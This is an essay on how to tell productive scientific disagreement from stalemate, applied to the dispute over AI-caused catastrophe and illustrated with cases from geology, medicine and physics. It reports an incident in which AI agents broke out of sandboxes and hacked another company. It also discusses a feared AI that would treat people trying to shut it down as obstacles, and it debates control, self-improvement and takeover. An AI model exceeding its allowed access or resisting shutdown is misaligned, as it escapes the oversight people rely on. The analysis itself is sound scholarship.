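# How to tell productive scientific disagreement from stalemate, and what the signs say about the dispute over AI catastrophe

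## Productive and stuck disagreements, and the dispute over AI catastrophe

Researchers in the same field who have read the same papers often disagree, sometimes for decades. A long disagreement may lead to new experiments and leave the field with a better theory than anyone began with, or it may drag on until the participants retire. An outsider sees much the same thing in either case, with qualified people arguing on both sides and not agreeing. Yet legislators, funders and patients have to act before the experts agree, and it matters to them whether the research is still making progress.

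The dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe puts outsiders in this position. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned. Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent over a few decades, according to *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

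### Stalemate and what resembles it

A *dissensus* is a lasting disagreement on one question among competent members of a research community. It is a *productive dissensus* when it gives the community evidence, tests or better theories it would otherwise have lacked. It is a *stalemate* when neither new evidence nor argument changes what the camps believe, test or work on. Neither definition depends on how bitter the disagreement is or how long it lasts.

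Ignorance is easy to mistake for stalemate because the question stays open in both cases, but people who only lacked evidence will change their minds when they get it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes starting from ignorance in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he should be, and then started reading.

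People may also agree on the facts and want different things. Gowers mentions a calculation that appeals to many who work on AI safety: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. Two people can accept that calculation and still disagree about whether a small chance of an enormous loss should outweigh losses that are certain. Experiments on AI systems will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

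In a verbal dispute, the parties use one word in two senses. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that warnings about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to machines, whereas any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), replies that such words are vague at the margins and clear at the extremes. People can argue about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. A useful check is to restate the dispute without the disputed word and see what disagreement remains. If Pinker and Alexander asked instead whether some machine will outdo the best humans at every kind of research, part of their disagreement would disappear. The rest would remain because Pinker also makes an empirical claim, that any system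 can learn about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow.

Disputes over method are harder to spot. Weinberger and Bradley (2020), in *Making Sense of Non-Factual Disagreement in Science*, collected cases in which scientists agree about the facts of their domain, differ over how to study it, and cannot say what they are disagreeing about. One case concerns consistency, the rule in epidemiology that if a person receives a treatment, her actual outcome is the one she would have had under that treatment. The rule looks like a tautology, but some epidemiologists treat it as an assumption that can fail, because one treatment may come in several versions. For example, a job-training course may help a volunteer but do nothing for someone who is forced to attend and resents it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats consistency as a theorem, because he would include the resentment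 in the description of the case from the start.

On Weinberger and Bradley's reading, the parties to this exchange favour different research strategies. None of them disputes a fact about courses or resentment. In disputes over frameworks, there may be no neutral way to compare the positions and no principled way to compromise between them. Such a dispute can still be productive if each strategy yields results that the other would have missed, but the two sides will not converge on a number.

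### Four markers at three levels

Whether a dissensus is productive depends on what the community would have lacked without it. Nobody can rerun a field's history to check, so observers have to rely on *markers*, which are observable features of a dispute that they treat as evidence that it is productive. There are four candidate markers here.

- The camps make rival predictions that a test could tell apart.
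- The gap between the camps narrows as evidence comes in.
- Each camp engages with the strongest work of the other.
- Participants change their minds when results surprise them.

A marker is evidence, as a fever is evidence of infection. It does not define productiveness, and either can occur without the other.

One can look for each marker in a single scientist, a camp or a whole research community, and the answers may differ. Suppose ten researchers put the probability of some claim at 80 per cent and ten others put it at 10 per cent, for an average of 45. If ten newcomers join the field and also say 10 per cent, the average falls to 33, and the community looks responsive even though nobody has changed her mind.

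A scientist who clings to a losing theory does poorly as an individual, but she may keep a line of experiments going that the field later needs. For this reason, the philosopher Miriam Solomon's social empiricism assesses how a community distributes its effort rather than how open-minded each member is. A community whose members all respond promptly to evidence can still fail if everyone abandons the less popular theory before anyone has tested it properly.

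### Credence, likelihood ratio and crux

We need a measure of belief to say whether someone has changed their view. A *credence* is a degree of belief, stated as a probability. A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over its rival. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If an event has a probability of 60 per cent under one hypothesis and 20 per cent under its rival, the likelihood ratio is 3.

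When the event happens, a person multiplies her odds by that ratio. Someone who began with odds of 1:4 on the hypothesis (a credence of 20 per cent) moves to 3:4, or about 43 per cent. Someone who began at 4:1 (80 per cent) moves to 12:1, or about 92 per cent. Both credences rise, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 49.

The sum works only if the two people agree on the 60 and the 20. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people took the break-in as evidence that AI systems will escape human control, but LeCun did not. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test such systems. If he thinks that bad engineering made the break-in equally probable whether or not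 humans can control advanced AI, then the break-in's likelihood ratio is 1, and he is right not to change his view. Anyone who calls him stubborn has to show that he should have assigned different likelihoods, which is much easier if he wrote his down beforehand.

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's credence in the disputed claim. A question may be a crux for only one party, in which case answering it will change only that party's credence.

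### The claim about AI, step by step

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Leaving aside deliberate misuse, the argument that AI will cause one depends on four steps: very capable AI arrives, it pursues aims that its makers did not intend, the safeguards fail, and the harm is irreversible. The probability that all four happen is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

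The product doesn't show where people differ. Suppose one person gives the arrival of very capable AI a 10 per cent chance and each remaining step 90 per cent, which comes to about 7 per cent. Another gives the failure of safeguards 10 per cent and every other step 90 per cent, and also arrives at about 7 per cent. They report the same credence but disagree about what AI will be able to do and whether anyone can control it.

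**Arrival.** Many of those who fear a catastrophe expect very capable AI to come through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which then build better ones in turn. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written by the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that this loop will begin within 2 to 10 years. LeCun thinks that large language models, the kind of AI that powers ChatGPT, are a dead end. He left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. If world models worked as he hopes, they would also lead to very capable AI, so his doubt about language models is not enough on its own to support his lack of concern.

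New evidence on self-improvement came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, as quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty", and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Some people in AI safety said that the result made them feel physically ill. Doubters answered that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Here too the two sides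 differ over the likelihood ratio, since more computing power could produce faster progress without a self-improvement loop. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't work out how much each cause contributed.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks amounts to a loop at all. In a note of September 2026, he points to software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. These teams ship software somewhat faster, but the gains for users remain unclear, and the companies still need their engineers. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with machines taking over whatever tasks people can specify and humans slowing the process at the points in between. He concedes that the experience of software engineering doesn't guarantee this.

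**Unintended aims.** According to IBTimes UK, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fears that an AI system pursuing some objective would treat people as obstacles if they tried to limit it or shut it down, though he does not expect it to be malicious. A common first objection is that a machine has no wants. Gowers raised it himself in a recorded conversation in January 2025. By October 2026 he counted it among the arguments that people think of when they first consider the question and that others have long had answers to, although he still would not commit himself to any particular view of the risk. One answer, given in The Indian Express's *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* (2026), is that a machine can do harm without wanting anything, because capability, access and a badly constrained objective may be enough.

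LeCun's remark about Hugging Face also bears on this step. If the agents did what they were asked, they had no rebellious purpose, but an agent that breaks into another company to carry out its instructions has still done something its makers did not intend. The incident gives some support to the claim about aims, at least in this weak form, but nobody has shown that far more capable systems would behave the same way.

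**Failure of safeguards.** The best-developed case against this step comes from Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will resemble electricity or the internet in that it may transform society, but over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They also argue that benefits and risks come from deploying a system, so many of the limits on its power lie outside it, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from later that year, they add that one can achieve *control* (keeping an AI system from doing harm, whatever its aims) without *alignment* (giving it the aims one wants). They think control requires no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

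The AI Futures Project rejects both halves of this. It does not think control without alignment is enough, and it expects the boldest adopters to set the pace. The only adopters that matter, in its view, are AI companies, the government and the military. A hospital that takes ten years to approve a diagnostic tool does nothing to slow an AI company that uses its own models the week it builds them. This is a good point against arguments based on average adoption. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is either incoherent or impossible, which the two groups debate separately.

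Recursive self-improvement is the central crux for the AI Futures authors. It barely matters to Narayanan and Kapoor, who believe that bottlenecks outside the AI systems would remain. But Narayanan makes a partial exception for a fully closed loop, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. He writes that the balance between human and machine "can break" there, and he recommends regulating it. Ball, who complains that talk of self-improvement has become "extreme", also wants laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development. So people who disagree about how likely such a loop is can still agree on what the law should forbid.

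**Irreversible harm.** According to IBTimes UK, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that an AI system would need four distinct capabilities to threaten human extinction, and that the threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These claims don't directly contradict each other, because humanity could permanently lose control of AI and still survive.

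Published probability estimates need the same care. Mint's *'I don't save for retirement now'* (2026) quotes an interview in which Soares puts the chance that humanity does not have another decade at "more than 50%". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent covers a few decades, and he calls it a gut feeling. Surveys and forecasting studies gather such estimates more systematically, but they also cover different outcomes and periods.

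### Why "two camps" is a simplification

For convenience, we can call people who give AI-caused catastrophe a substantial probability this century the *concerned camp*, and people who give it a very low probability or reject the framing the *sceptical camp*. Many in the sceptical camp reject the framing. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern and derails policy. *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (ITWeb, 2026) asks who approves an AI system, who checks its outputs and who answers for its failures, and points out that an unreliable system with too much authority can already do major harm. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

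These critics need not deny any of the four steps. They object to where attention goes and whom the warnings serve, and someone could agree with them while putting the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. Profiting from a prediction doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to discount what company executives say. The same applies to LeCun, whose company stands to gain if his rivals' technology falls short.

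Other positions fit neither camp well. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are AI sceptics and say their expectations for the labour market are fairly aggressive by economists' standards. Ball grants that people who fear AI self-improvement have been right about a lot, but worries that their remedies will ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity could lose control of it. He also strongly believes that a good outcome is possible if the industry changes course, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports. Soares, by contrast, wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI.

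Alliances in the dispute have changed faster than the arguments. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun says that the American left had long distrusted AI safety researchers as part of the Silicon Valley tribe, but that the two groups came together after the Hugging Face break-in, helped by anger about data centres. Some of the people now campaigning together may have changed their minds about how likely catastrophe is, while others may not have.

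Part of the dispute also resembles the cases that Weinberger and Bradley describe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay states a worldview and does not defend a proposition. When Scott Alexander and his coauthors on *AI 2027* pressed them for a picture of 2035 or 2045, they replied that detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. They declined to answer Alexander point by point because the questions he considered decisive were not the ones they considered decisive, though the two groups have since worked on a joint statement of what they agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their guide that the sides differ even about the present, for example about how fast people are taking up AI. Better measurement could reduce that disagreement, at least.

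## Why a long disagreement is not by itself a fault

The length of a dispute is easy to measure and seems informative. Competent people with the same evidence ought to agree eventually, so the longer they disagree, the more an outsider suspects pride, financial interest or confused thinking.

The history of peptic ulcers should weaken the suspicion that a long disagreement is a fault in itself. At the end of the nineteenth century, researchers had two hypotheses about the cause of ulcers, bacteria and stomach acid. In 1954 a large study by E. Palmer seemed to refute the bacterial hypothesis, and most researchers dropped it. The philosopher Šešelja (2026) points out in *Scientific Disagreements* that Palmer used a method already known to be unreliable. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium responsible. When they submitted their results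 to a major Australian gastroenterology conference in 1983, the organisers rejected them, though they accepted 56 of the 67 abstracts submitted. The field had agreed on a mistake for nearly thirty years, and patients would have been better off if the dispute had continued.

The length of a dispute can even count in its favour. Šešelja treats it, along with the number and expertise of the participants, only as indirect evidence that a disagreement is rational, meaning that each side reached its position by sound deliberation. She has in mind scientists who find it hard to judge whether their opponents are reasoning well because they are convinced those opponents are wrong. But two sides can reason soundly for decades and learn nothing new, so even good evidence that a dispute is rational would not show that it is productive.

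### Whether to give way

A serious argument supports the expectation that experts should converge. Two friends who know they are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets 43 dollars and the other 45. At least one has made a mistake, and neither has any reason to think it was the other, so both should become less confident in their answers.

*Conciliationism* generalises from such cases. It holds that if you learn that an *epistemic peer* (someone equally well placed to judge) has a different credence from yours, you should move yours significantly closer to theirs. *Steadfastness* is the policy of keeping your own credence. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) observe in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* that conciliationism is a leading view among epistemologists, while philosophers of science often defend steadfastness because it stops a field from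 agreeing too early on something false.

Their main example comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Johan Giesecke advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson led the response team at Imperial College London. Although the two men had more or less the same data, mostly from China and Italy, they continued to disagree about what proportion of infected people would die and whether severe restrictions would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run.

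Cocchiaro and Trpin consider several excuses for holding firm and reject them all. One is that no two scientists are exact equals, but conciliationism only requires them to be about equally likely to get such questions right. Another is that thin evidence may permit more than one rational opinion. Even then, disagreement is a sign that someone's opinion is inaccurate, though not that anyone has reasoned badly. A third is to treat the opponent as less reliable because she disagrees, but that rule would let a mathematics undergraduate dismiss two professors with Fields medals.

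Ferguson also had the excuse that most epidemiologists agreed with him, as he said in April 2020, when much of the relevant research had not yet gone through peer review. He probably meant the epidemiologists he knew. If they shared his training and assumptions, their agreement was weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would have been.

Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly release, long after the evidence had turned against it. Many naturalists resisted Darwin until they died. The defence of such steadfastness is that holdouts can still help their field by keeping alternatives alive. Cocchiaro and Trpin think a conflict remains, because a scientist who holds firm for the good of the field still has to take her peers' disagreement as a warning that she may be wrong.

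They offer no formula for choosing between the two policies, but they name four things to consider.

- **Further evidence.** If more is on the way, holding firm makes sense. Two teams with different theories of a rare disease should each carry on. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover, and who can't go and look, should both become less sure.
- **Diversity.** Holding firm is worth more when giving way would leave a promising hypothesis without anyone to test it.
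- **Urgency.** In an emergency, either policy may be reasonable, depending on how much evidence there is and what delay would cost.
- **Values.** A commitment to precaution or to personal freedom may explain why a scientist won't budge. It doesn't automatically make her belief rational.

On this basis, they think Giesecke and Ferguson may well have been rational to keep their positions. They also acknowledge that doing so may have caused harm, citing research that found stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden.

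The first consideration is the most useful to an observer, who can check whether new evidence is still coming in. Astronomers who have disagreed for forty years and will have a new telescope next year have a better reason to hold firm than two people who have argued for a month with no new evidence to come. But somebody has to collect the evidence, and nobody will if everyone who favours a hypothesis abandons it.

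### How a community can agree too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman presented a computer model of this problem in papers published in 2007 and 2010. In its simplest version, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, such as an old treatment and a new one. They know how often the old method works, but not whether the new one is a little better or a little worse. Each scientist uses whichever method she currently thinks is better and shares her successes and failures with the colleagues she is connected to. Everyone then updates her credences correctly, and nobody is stubborn or dishonest. The problem arises because only scientists who use the new method produce evidence about it.

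A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the old method works half the time, and the new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The true figure is 60. Three scientists each think it 60 per cent likely that the new method is better, so each tries it ten times. They get three, five and six successes. Each success multiplies the odds that the new method is better by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each failure divides them by 1.5.

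If the three scientists pool their results, they have 14 successes and 16 failures. Their credence falls to 40 per cent and they all return to the old method. They will never discover that they were unlucky, because nobody will still be testing the new one. If each scientist goes by her own results for the time being, the first scientist's credence falls to 23 per cent and she gives up on the new method, while the second's stays at 60 and the third's rises to 77. Those two keep testing it, and their results can later persuade the first to try it again.

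With these numbers, if all three pool their results, they all give up after the first round about one time in ten. If they keep their results to themselves for that round, they all give up less than one time in two hundred. Zollman's simulations showed the same pattern. Communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled faster, but they settled on the worse method more often than those in which each scientist heard only from a few neighbours. Strong initial opinions gave similar protection, because one bad run wasn't enough to overturn them. But strong opinions combined with slow communication did harm, because the community then took too long to settle.

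Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later reran the model with a wider range of settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They reported that slow communication helps only when the truth is hard to learn, because there are few scientists, each runs few trials and the two methods are nearly equal. In the example above, too, if each scientist ran a hundred trials instead of ten, pooling would mislead them less than one time in a thousand, and there would be little reason to delay it.

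The model therefore gives a reason to value lasting disagreement only where evidence is scarce and noisy and people stop studying whatever they stop believing. That last condition is an assumption, and it doesn't always hold for real scientists. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that it can be rational to pursue a theory without believing it is the best one available. A scientist who does this can move her beliefs toward her critics' while continuing her experiments, which would considerably ease the conflict between conciliationism and steadfastness. It is unclear, though, how many scientists could get funding to work this way.

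### Solomon's conditions for good dissent

In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Miriam Solomon argues for judging communities rather than individual scientists, and sets out when a community ought to disagree.

Her central term is *decision vector*, which covers anything that inclines a scientist towards one theory or another. Most people would call many of these influences biases, but she avoids the word because the same influence can do good or harm. *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* (Rolin and Wray, 2008) lists among her examples the desire for fame, which can drive one scientist to work to a higher standard and another to commit fraud.

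*Empirical* decision vectors incline people towards theories that have had some success, such as making a correct prediction, explaining known facts or giving control over a natural process. Examples are striking data and a scientist's fondness for data she collected herself. *Non-empirical* decision vectors, such as pride, peer pressure, deference to authority and a taste for simple theories, have no such connection to success.

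Roy (2022), in *A Brief Exposition of Miriam Solomon's Social Empiricism*, lists three conditions under which, on Solomon's account, a community ought to disagree:

1. Each of the competing theories has some empirical success.
2. The empirical decision vectors favour the theories in proportion to their successes.
3. The non-empirical decision vectors are equally distributed among the theories.

The first condition rules out theories that have explained and predicted nothing. The second allows a more successful theory to attract more people, while its rivals keep some. The third requires that pride, patronage and the rest do not all favor the same theory. On Solomon's account, consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes available in its domain. Wylie (2008), in *A more social epistemology*, describes such a consensus as a rare limiting case. None of these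 conditions depends on how long a dispute has lasted.

Solomon's example of a good disagreement is evolutionary biology after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most naturalists soon accepted that species had evolved, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause. Some thought that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Others thought that lineages develop along fixed paths, or that new species arise in sudden jumps. Each view had some evidence in its favour. The geographical distribution of species fitted natural selection, for example, while some series of fossils seemed to run in a single direction, as the theory of fixed paths predicted. The argument lasted some seventy years, until biologists combined natural selection with genetics, but Solomon still counts it as a good distribution of research effort.

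In *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, also from 2001, Solomon briefly describes her less good case, genetics before the discovery of the structure of DNA. Mendelian geneticists held that the chromosomes in a cell's nucleus control heredity, but they faced a serious difficulty known as Lillie's paradox. The cells of one body contain the same chromosomes, so how can the chromosomes produce and control cells as different as nerve and muscle? The Mendelians mostly set the problem aside. Embryologists and many European biologists did not, and some looked for an answer in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Boris Ephrussi, who came out of this tradition in France, did work on the cytoplasm that later proved vital for understanding how cells regulate their genes.

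Up to that point the disagreement was productive, but the Mendelians had most of the non-empirical advantages, including support from American institutions, industry and the eugenics movement. As a result, geneticists took many years to absorb Barbara McClintock's work on interactions between genes and Ruth Sager's on inheritance through the cytoplasm. They never absorbed some of Tracy Sonneborn's work, on inheritance through structures in the cytoplasm. Solomon concludes that there is "no invisible hand of reason" to ensure that a community spreads its effort well.

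Both disputes lasted for decades. The fault in the genetics dispute was that one side's results received too little attention. An observer at the time could have noticed this from what geneticists taught and cited.

Solomon's third condition would have been much harder to check. Rolin and Wray point out that scientists seldom report their non-empirical reasons, and may hide them if they have ties to a church or an industry. Solomon identifies the religious belief of the captain of the *Beagle* as one influence on Darwin's acceptance of evolution. It is hard to imagine how a funding agency could detect an influence like that, let alone balance it. The second condition is also difficult because, as Roy notes, nobody knows how successful a line of research will be until someone has done it.

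Rolin and Wray also object that distributing people among theories isn't enough, because camps that never answer one another may leave the community "fragmented and stagnated". They want each scientist, or at least someone in each group, to accept a duty to defend or revise the group's views when others properly challenge them. The philosopher Helen Longino set out conditions for such criticism. Rolin and Wray's point seems right to me as an amendment to Solomon's view rather than a refutation.

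### Continental drift, 1912 to the late 1960s

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and since moved apart. His theory explained the geological similarities between South America and South Africa, the distribution of fossils across the Southern Hemisphere, and signs that regions once had very different climates. It did not explain what moved the continents. Wegener thought they pushed through the ocean floor, which seemed physically impossible.

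His opponents explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. They also had physics on their side, and the prestige of the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who argued that drift could not happen. Solomon finds that geologists took sides on this mixed evidence rather than staying generally undecided, and that those who had done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence was, tended to favour drift.

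Arthur Holmes was one of them. In the late 1920s he proposed that convection currents inside the Earth carry the continents along, which removed the most serious part of the mechanical objection. His 1944 textbook, *Principles of Physical Geology*, argued for drift and became the standard work in English outside the United States. Many of the young British scientists who later helped create plate tectonics had learned their geology from it.

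Solomon calls this a fruitful distribution of research effort. But in Šešelja's account, many North American earth scientists thought drift was futile and some ridiculed it, so researchers largely abandoned it for thirty years, even though the arguments available at the time made it worth pursuing. The two accounts differ more in their verdict than in their facts, and Šešelja's verdict is better for the middle decades. A small minority did keep drift alive, and the field later benefited, but drift had successes in several fields, and by Solomon's own second condition it deserved far more attention than it got.

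New measurements ended the dispute. Volcanic rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they cool, and by the 1960s these records indicated that the continents had moved. Researchers surveying deep-sea ridges then found magnetic stripes parallel to the ridges, as expected if new sea floor forms there and spreads outwards. Measurements of plate movement followed. In *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, published in Physics Today, the historian Naomi Oreskes says that more than two dozen scientists did the key work of turning these findings into a theory of the whole crust.

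Geologists changed their minds at different times and for different reasons. According to Solomon, specialists in rock magnetism accepted drift first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers and finally the geologists who studied the continents. People tended to be persuaded by evidence from their own field, and those whose own results had seemed to count against drift held out longer. Peer pressure and well-staged conferences also helped to persuade them. Solomon thinks the community could still reach the right answer because plate tectonics by then had successes in every specialism, so each group's partiality for its own data led it to the same theory.

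Oreskes disputes this in *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008), arguing that perhaps no theory in history has met Solomon's standard for consensus, and that plate tectonics, Solomon's model case, did not. *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, Wesloh's seminar slides on Oreskes's paper, lists two areas in which anomalies remained: the internal structure and strength of the Earth, and certain persistent features of the continents.

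The slides also summarise Solomon's published reply that the goal of science is empirical success, not consensus for its own sake. If so, it doesn't matter much that fields rarely earn a perfect consensus. Wesloh notes that in 1994 Solomon required only that the chosen theory have *greater* empirical success than its rivals. Plate tectonics easily passes that test. But Mendelian genetics might too, and then Solomon would lose her reason for criticising the consensus of the 1950s.

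Oreskes also objects that Solomon values dissent without considering how people have used it politically, to challenge the evidence that tobacco causes cancer and that human activity is warming the climate. Such manufactured dissent can last as long as someone will pay for it. Solomon answers that she does not favour all dissent, and that dissent is scientifically productive when it develops empirical successes that other theories lack. This is a good answer in principle, and it excludes campaigns that only cast doubt on other people's results. But Wesloh asks how anyone can recognise productive dissent except in hindsight, and Solomon's conditions offer little help with that.

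### What an observer could have seen at the time

The dispute over continental drift was 23 years old in 1935 and 53 years old in 1965. Someone judging it only by its length would have thought it more hopeless in 1965, even though it was about to end.

An observer who didn't know which side was right could still have seen that the dispute had changed between 1935 and 1965. In 1935 few North American geologists were working on drift. By 1965 researchers were collecting measurements that bore directly on the question, and specialists in one field after another were changing their minds. A useful marker must likewise be visible while the dispute is going on, even to people who don't know which theory will succeed or what private motives the scientists have.

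A quiet period in a dispute can be mistaken for a stalemate. In 1950 the dispute over continental drift would have looked like one by almost any outward sign, yet students in Britain were learning about drift from Holmes. When only a handful of people work on one side of a question, a lack of visible progress may mean that nobody has yet done the research.

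## Rival predictions that can be tested

Matching magnetic stripes on either side of ocean ridges helped end the dispute over continental drift because only supporters of drift had a reason to expect them. If the sea floor did not move, the match would be a strange coincidence.

The eclipse of 1919 was a cleaner test. Arthur Eddington's teams photographed stars close to the darkened Sun to measure how much its gravity bends light. Einstein's theory predicted a shift of 1.75 seconds of arc at the Sun's edge, and a calculation from Newton's physics gave half as much. Astronomers knew both figures before the eclipse.

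A prediction is most useful for telling two camps apart when it meets four conditions.

- **Divergence.** The camps give clearly different probabilities to the same outcome.
- **Commitment.** Both do so before anyone knows the result.
- **Agreed judging.** Both accept the method for deciding what happened.
- **Timing.** The result comes in before the event they are arguing about.

The further apart two camps' predictions are, the more strongly the result favours one of them. Suppose an outsider thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right. If one camp gave an outcome a 70 per cent chance and the other gave it 30, and it happens, the odds move to 7:3 in favour of the first camp. Three results like that would move them to nearly 13:1. If the camps had said 55 and 45, even ten results in a row would move the odds only to about 7:1.

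Timing rarely matters in geology but matters a great deal in a dispute about extinction. A forecast that humanity will be extinct by 2100 could meet the other three conditions and still be useless as a test, because nobody would be alive to check it if it came true.

A prediction that only one side makes is also less useful. If Newton's defenders had given no figure in 1919, they could have said afterwards that their physics allowed the larger shift, and nothing they had said before would have contradicted them.

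### The Duhem problem

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Scientists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions about their instruments, the background conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

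Uranus did not move as Newton's theory seemed to require. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune there. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what the theory predicted, so Le Verrier reasoned the same way and proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravity.

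A prediction is therefore a poor test if it depends mainly on assumptions that a camp can easily give up. For example, someone who wrongly predicts that no AI agents will break out of their test sandbox this year can blame the sandbox, as LeCun did after the Hugging Face break-in.

The two sides can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by agreeing in advance which assumptions to treat as settled and what each will concede if the result goes against it.

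### Interpretations of quantum mechanics

Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what quantum mechanics describes. The theory represents an electron by a wave function, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. The wave function usually allows several results, but physicists only ever see one. In textbook versions of the Copenhagen interpretation, the wave function collapses to a single result when someone makes a measurement. In the many-worlds interpretation, it never collapses, and every result happens in its own branch of the universe. In David Bohm's interpretation, electrons always have definite positions, and the wave function guides them.

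These interpretations of quantum mechanics give the same probabilities for any experiment that physicists can now perform, so the dispute fails the test of divergent predictions. Physicists have not reached agreement either. When Nature surveyed more than 1,100 of them in 2025, just over a third chose the Copenhagen interpretation, which was the most popular answer.

Collapse models are an exception because they change the theory's equations. In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that each particle's wave function collapses spontaneously, on average once in 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, so a single electron's would almost never collapse. An object containing 10<sup>23</sup> particles would undergo about ten million collapses a second, which would explain why nobody sees a table in two places at once. The collapses should also jolt particles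 at random, making matter warm up very slightly and give off faint radiation. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had not found the radiation predicted by the simplest version of a related model, in which gravity causes the collapse. Other versions have not been ruled out, though each new null result narrows the possibilities.

The rest of the dispute looks like a stalemate, because Bohm and his opponents predicted the same observations, but it led to one of the most important results in modern physics. In Bohm's 1952 theory, a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle somewhere else, which led John Bell to ask whether a better theory of that kind could avoid this. In 1964 he proved that none could, because any theory without such influences must obey a limit on how strongly distant measurements agree, and quantum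 mechanics breaks that limit. Experimenters began testing this in the 1970s and found that real measurements exceed the limit too.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium set out to meet all four conditions when it compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. *Integrated information theory*, which Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with information that a system holds as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. Its supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

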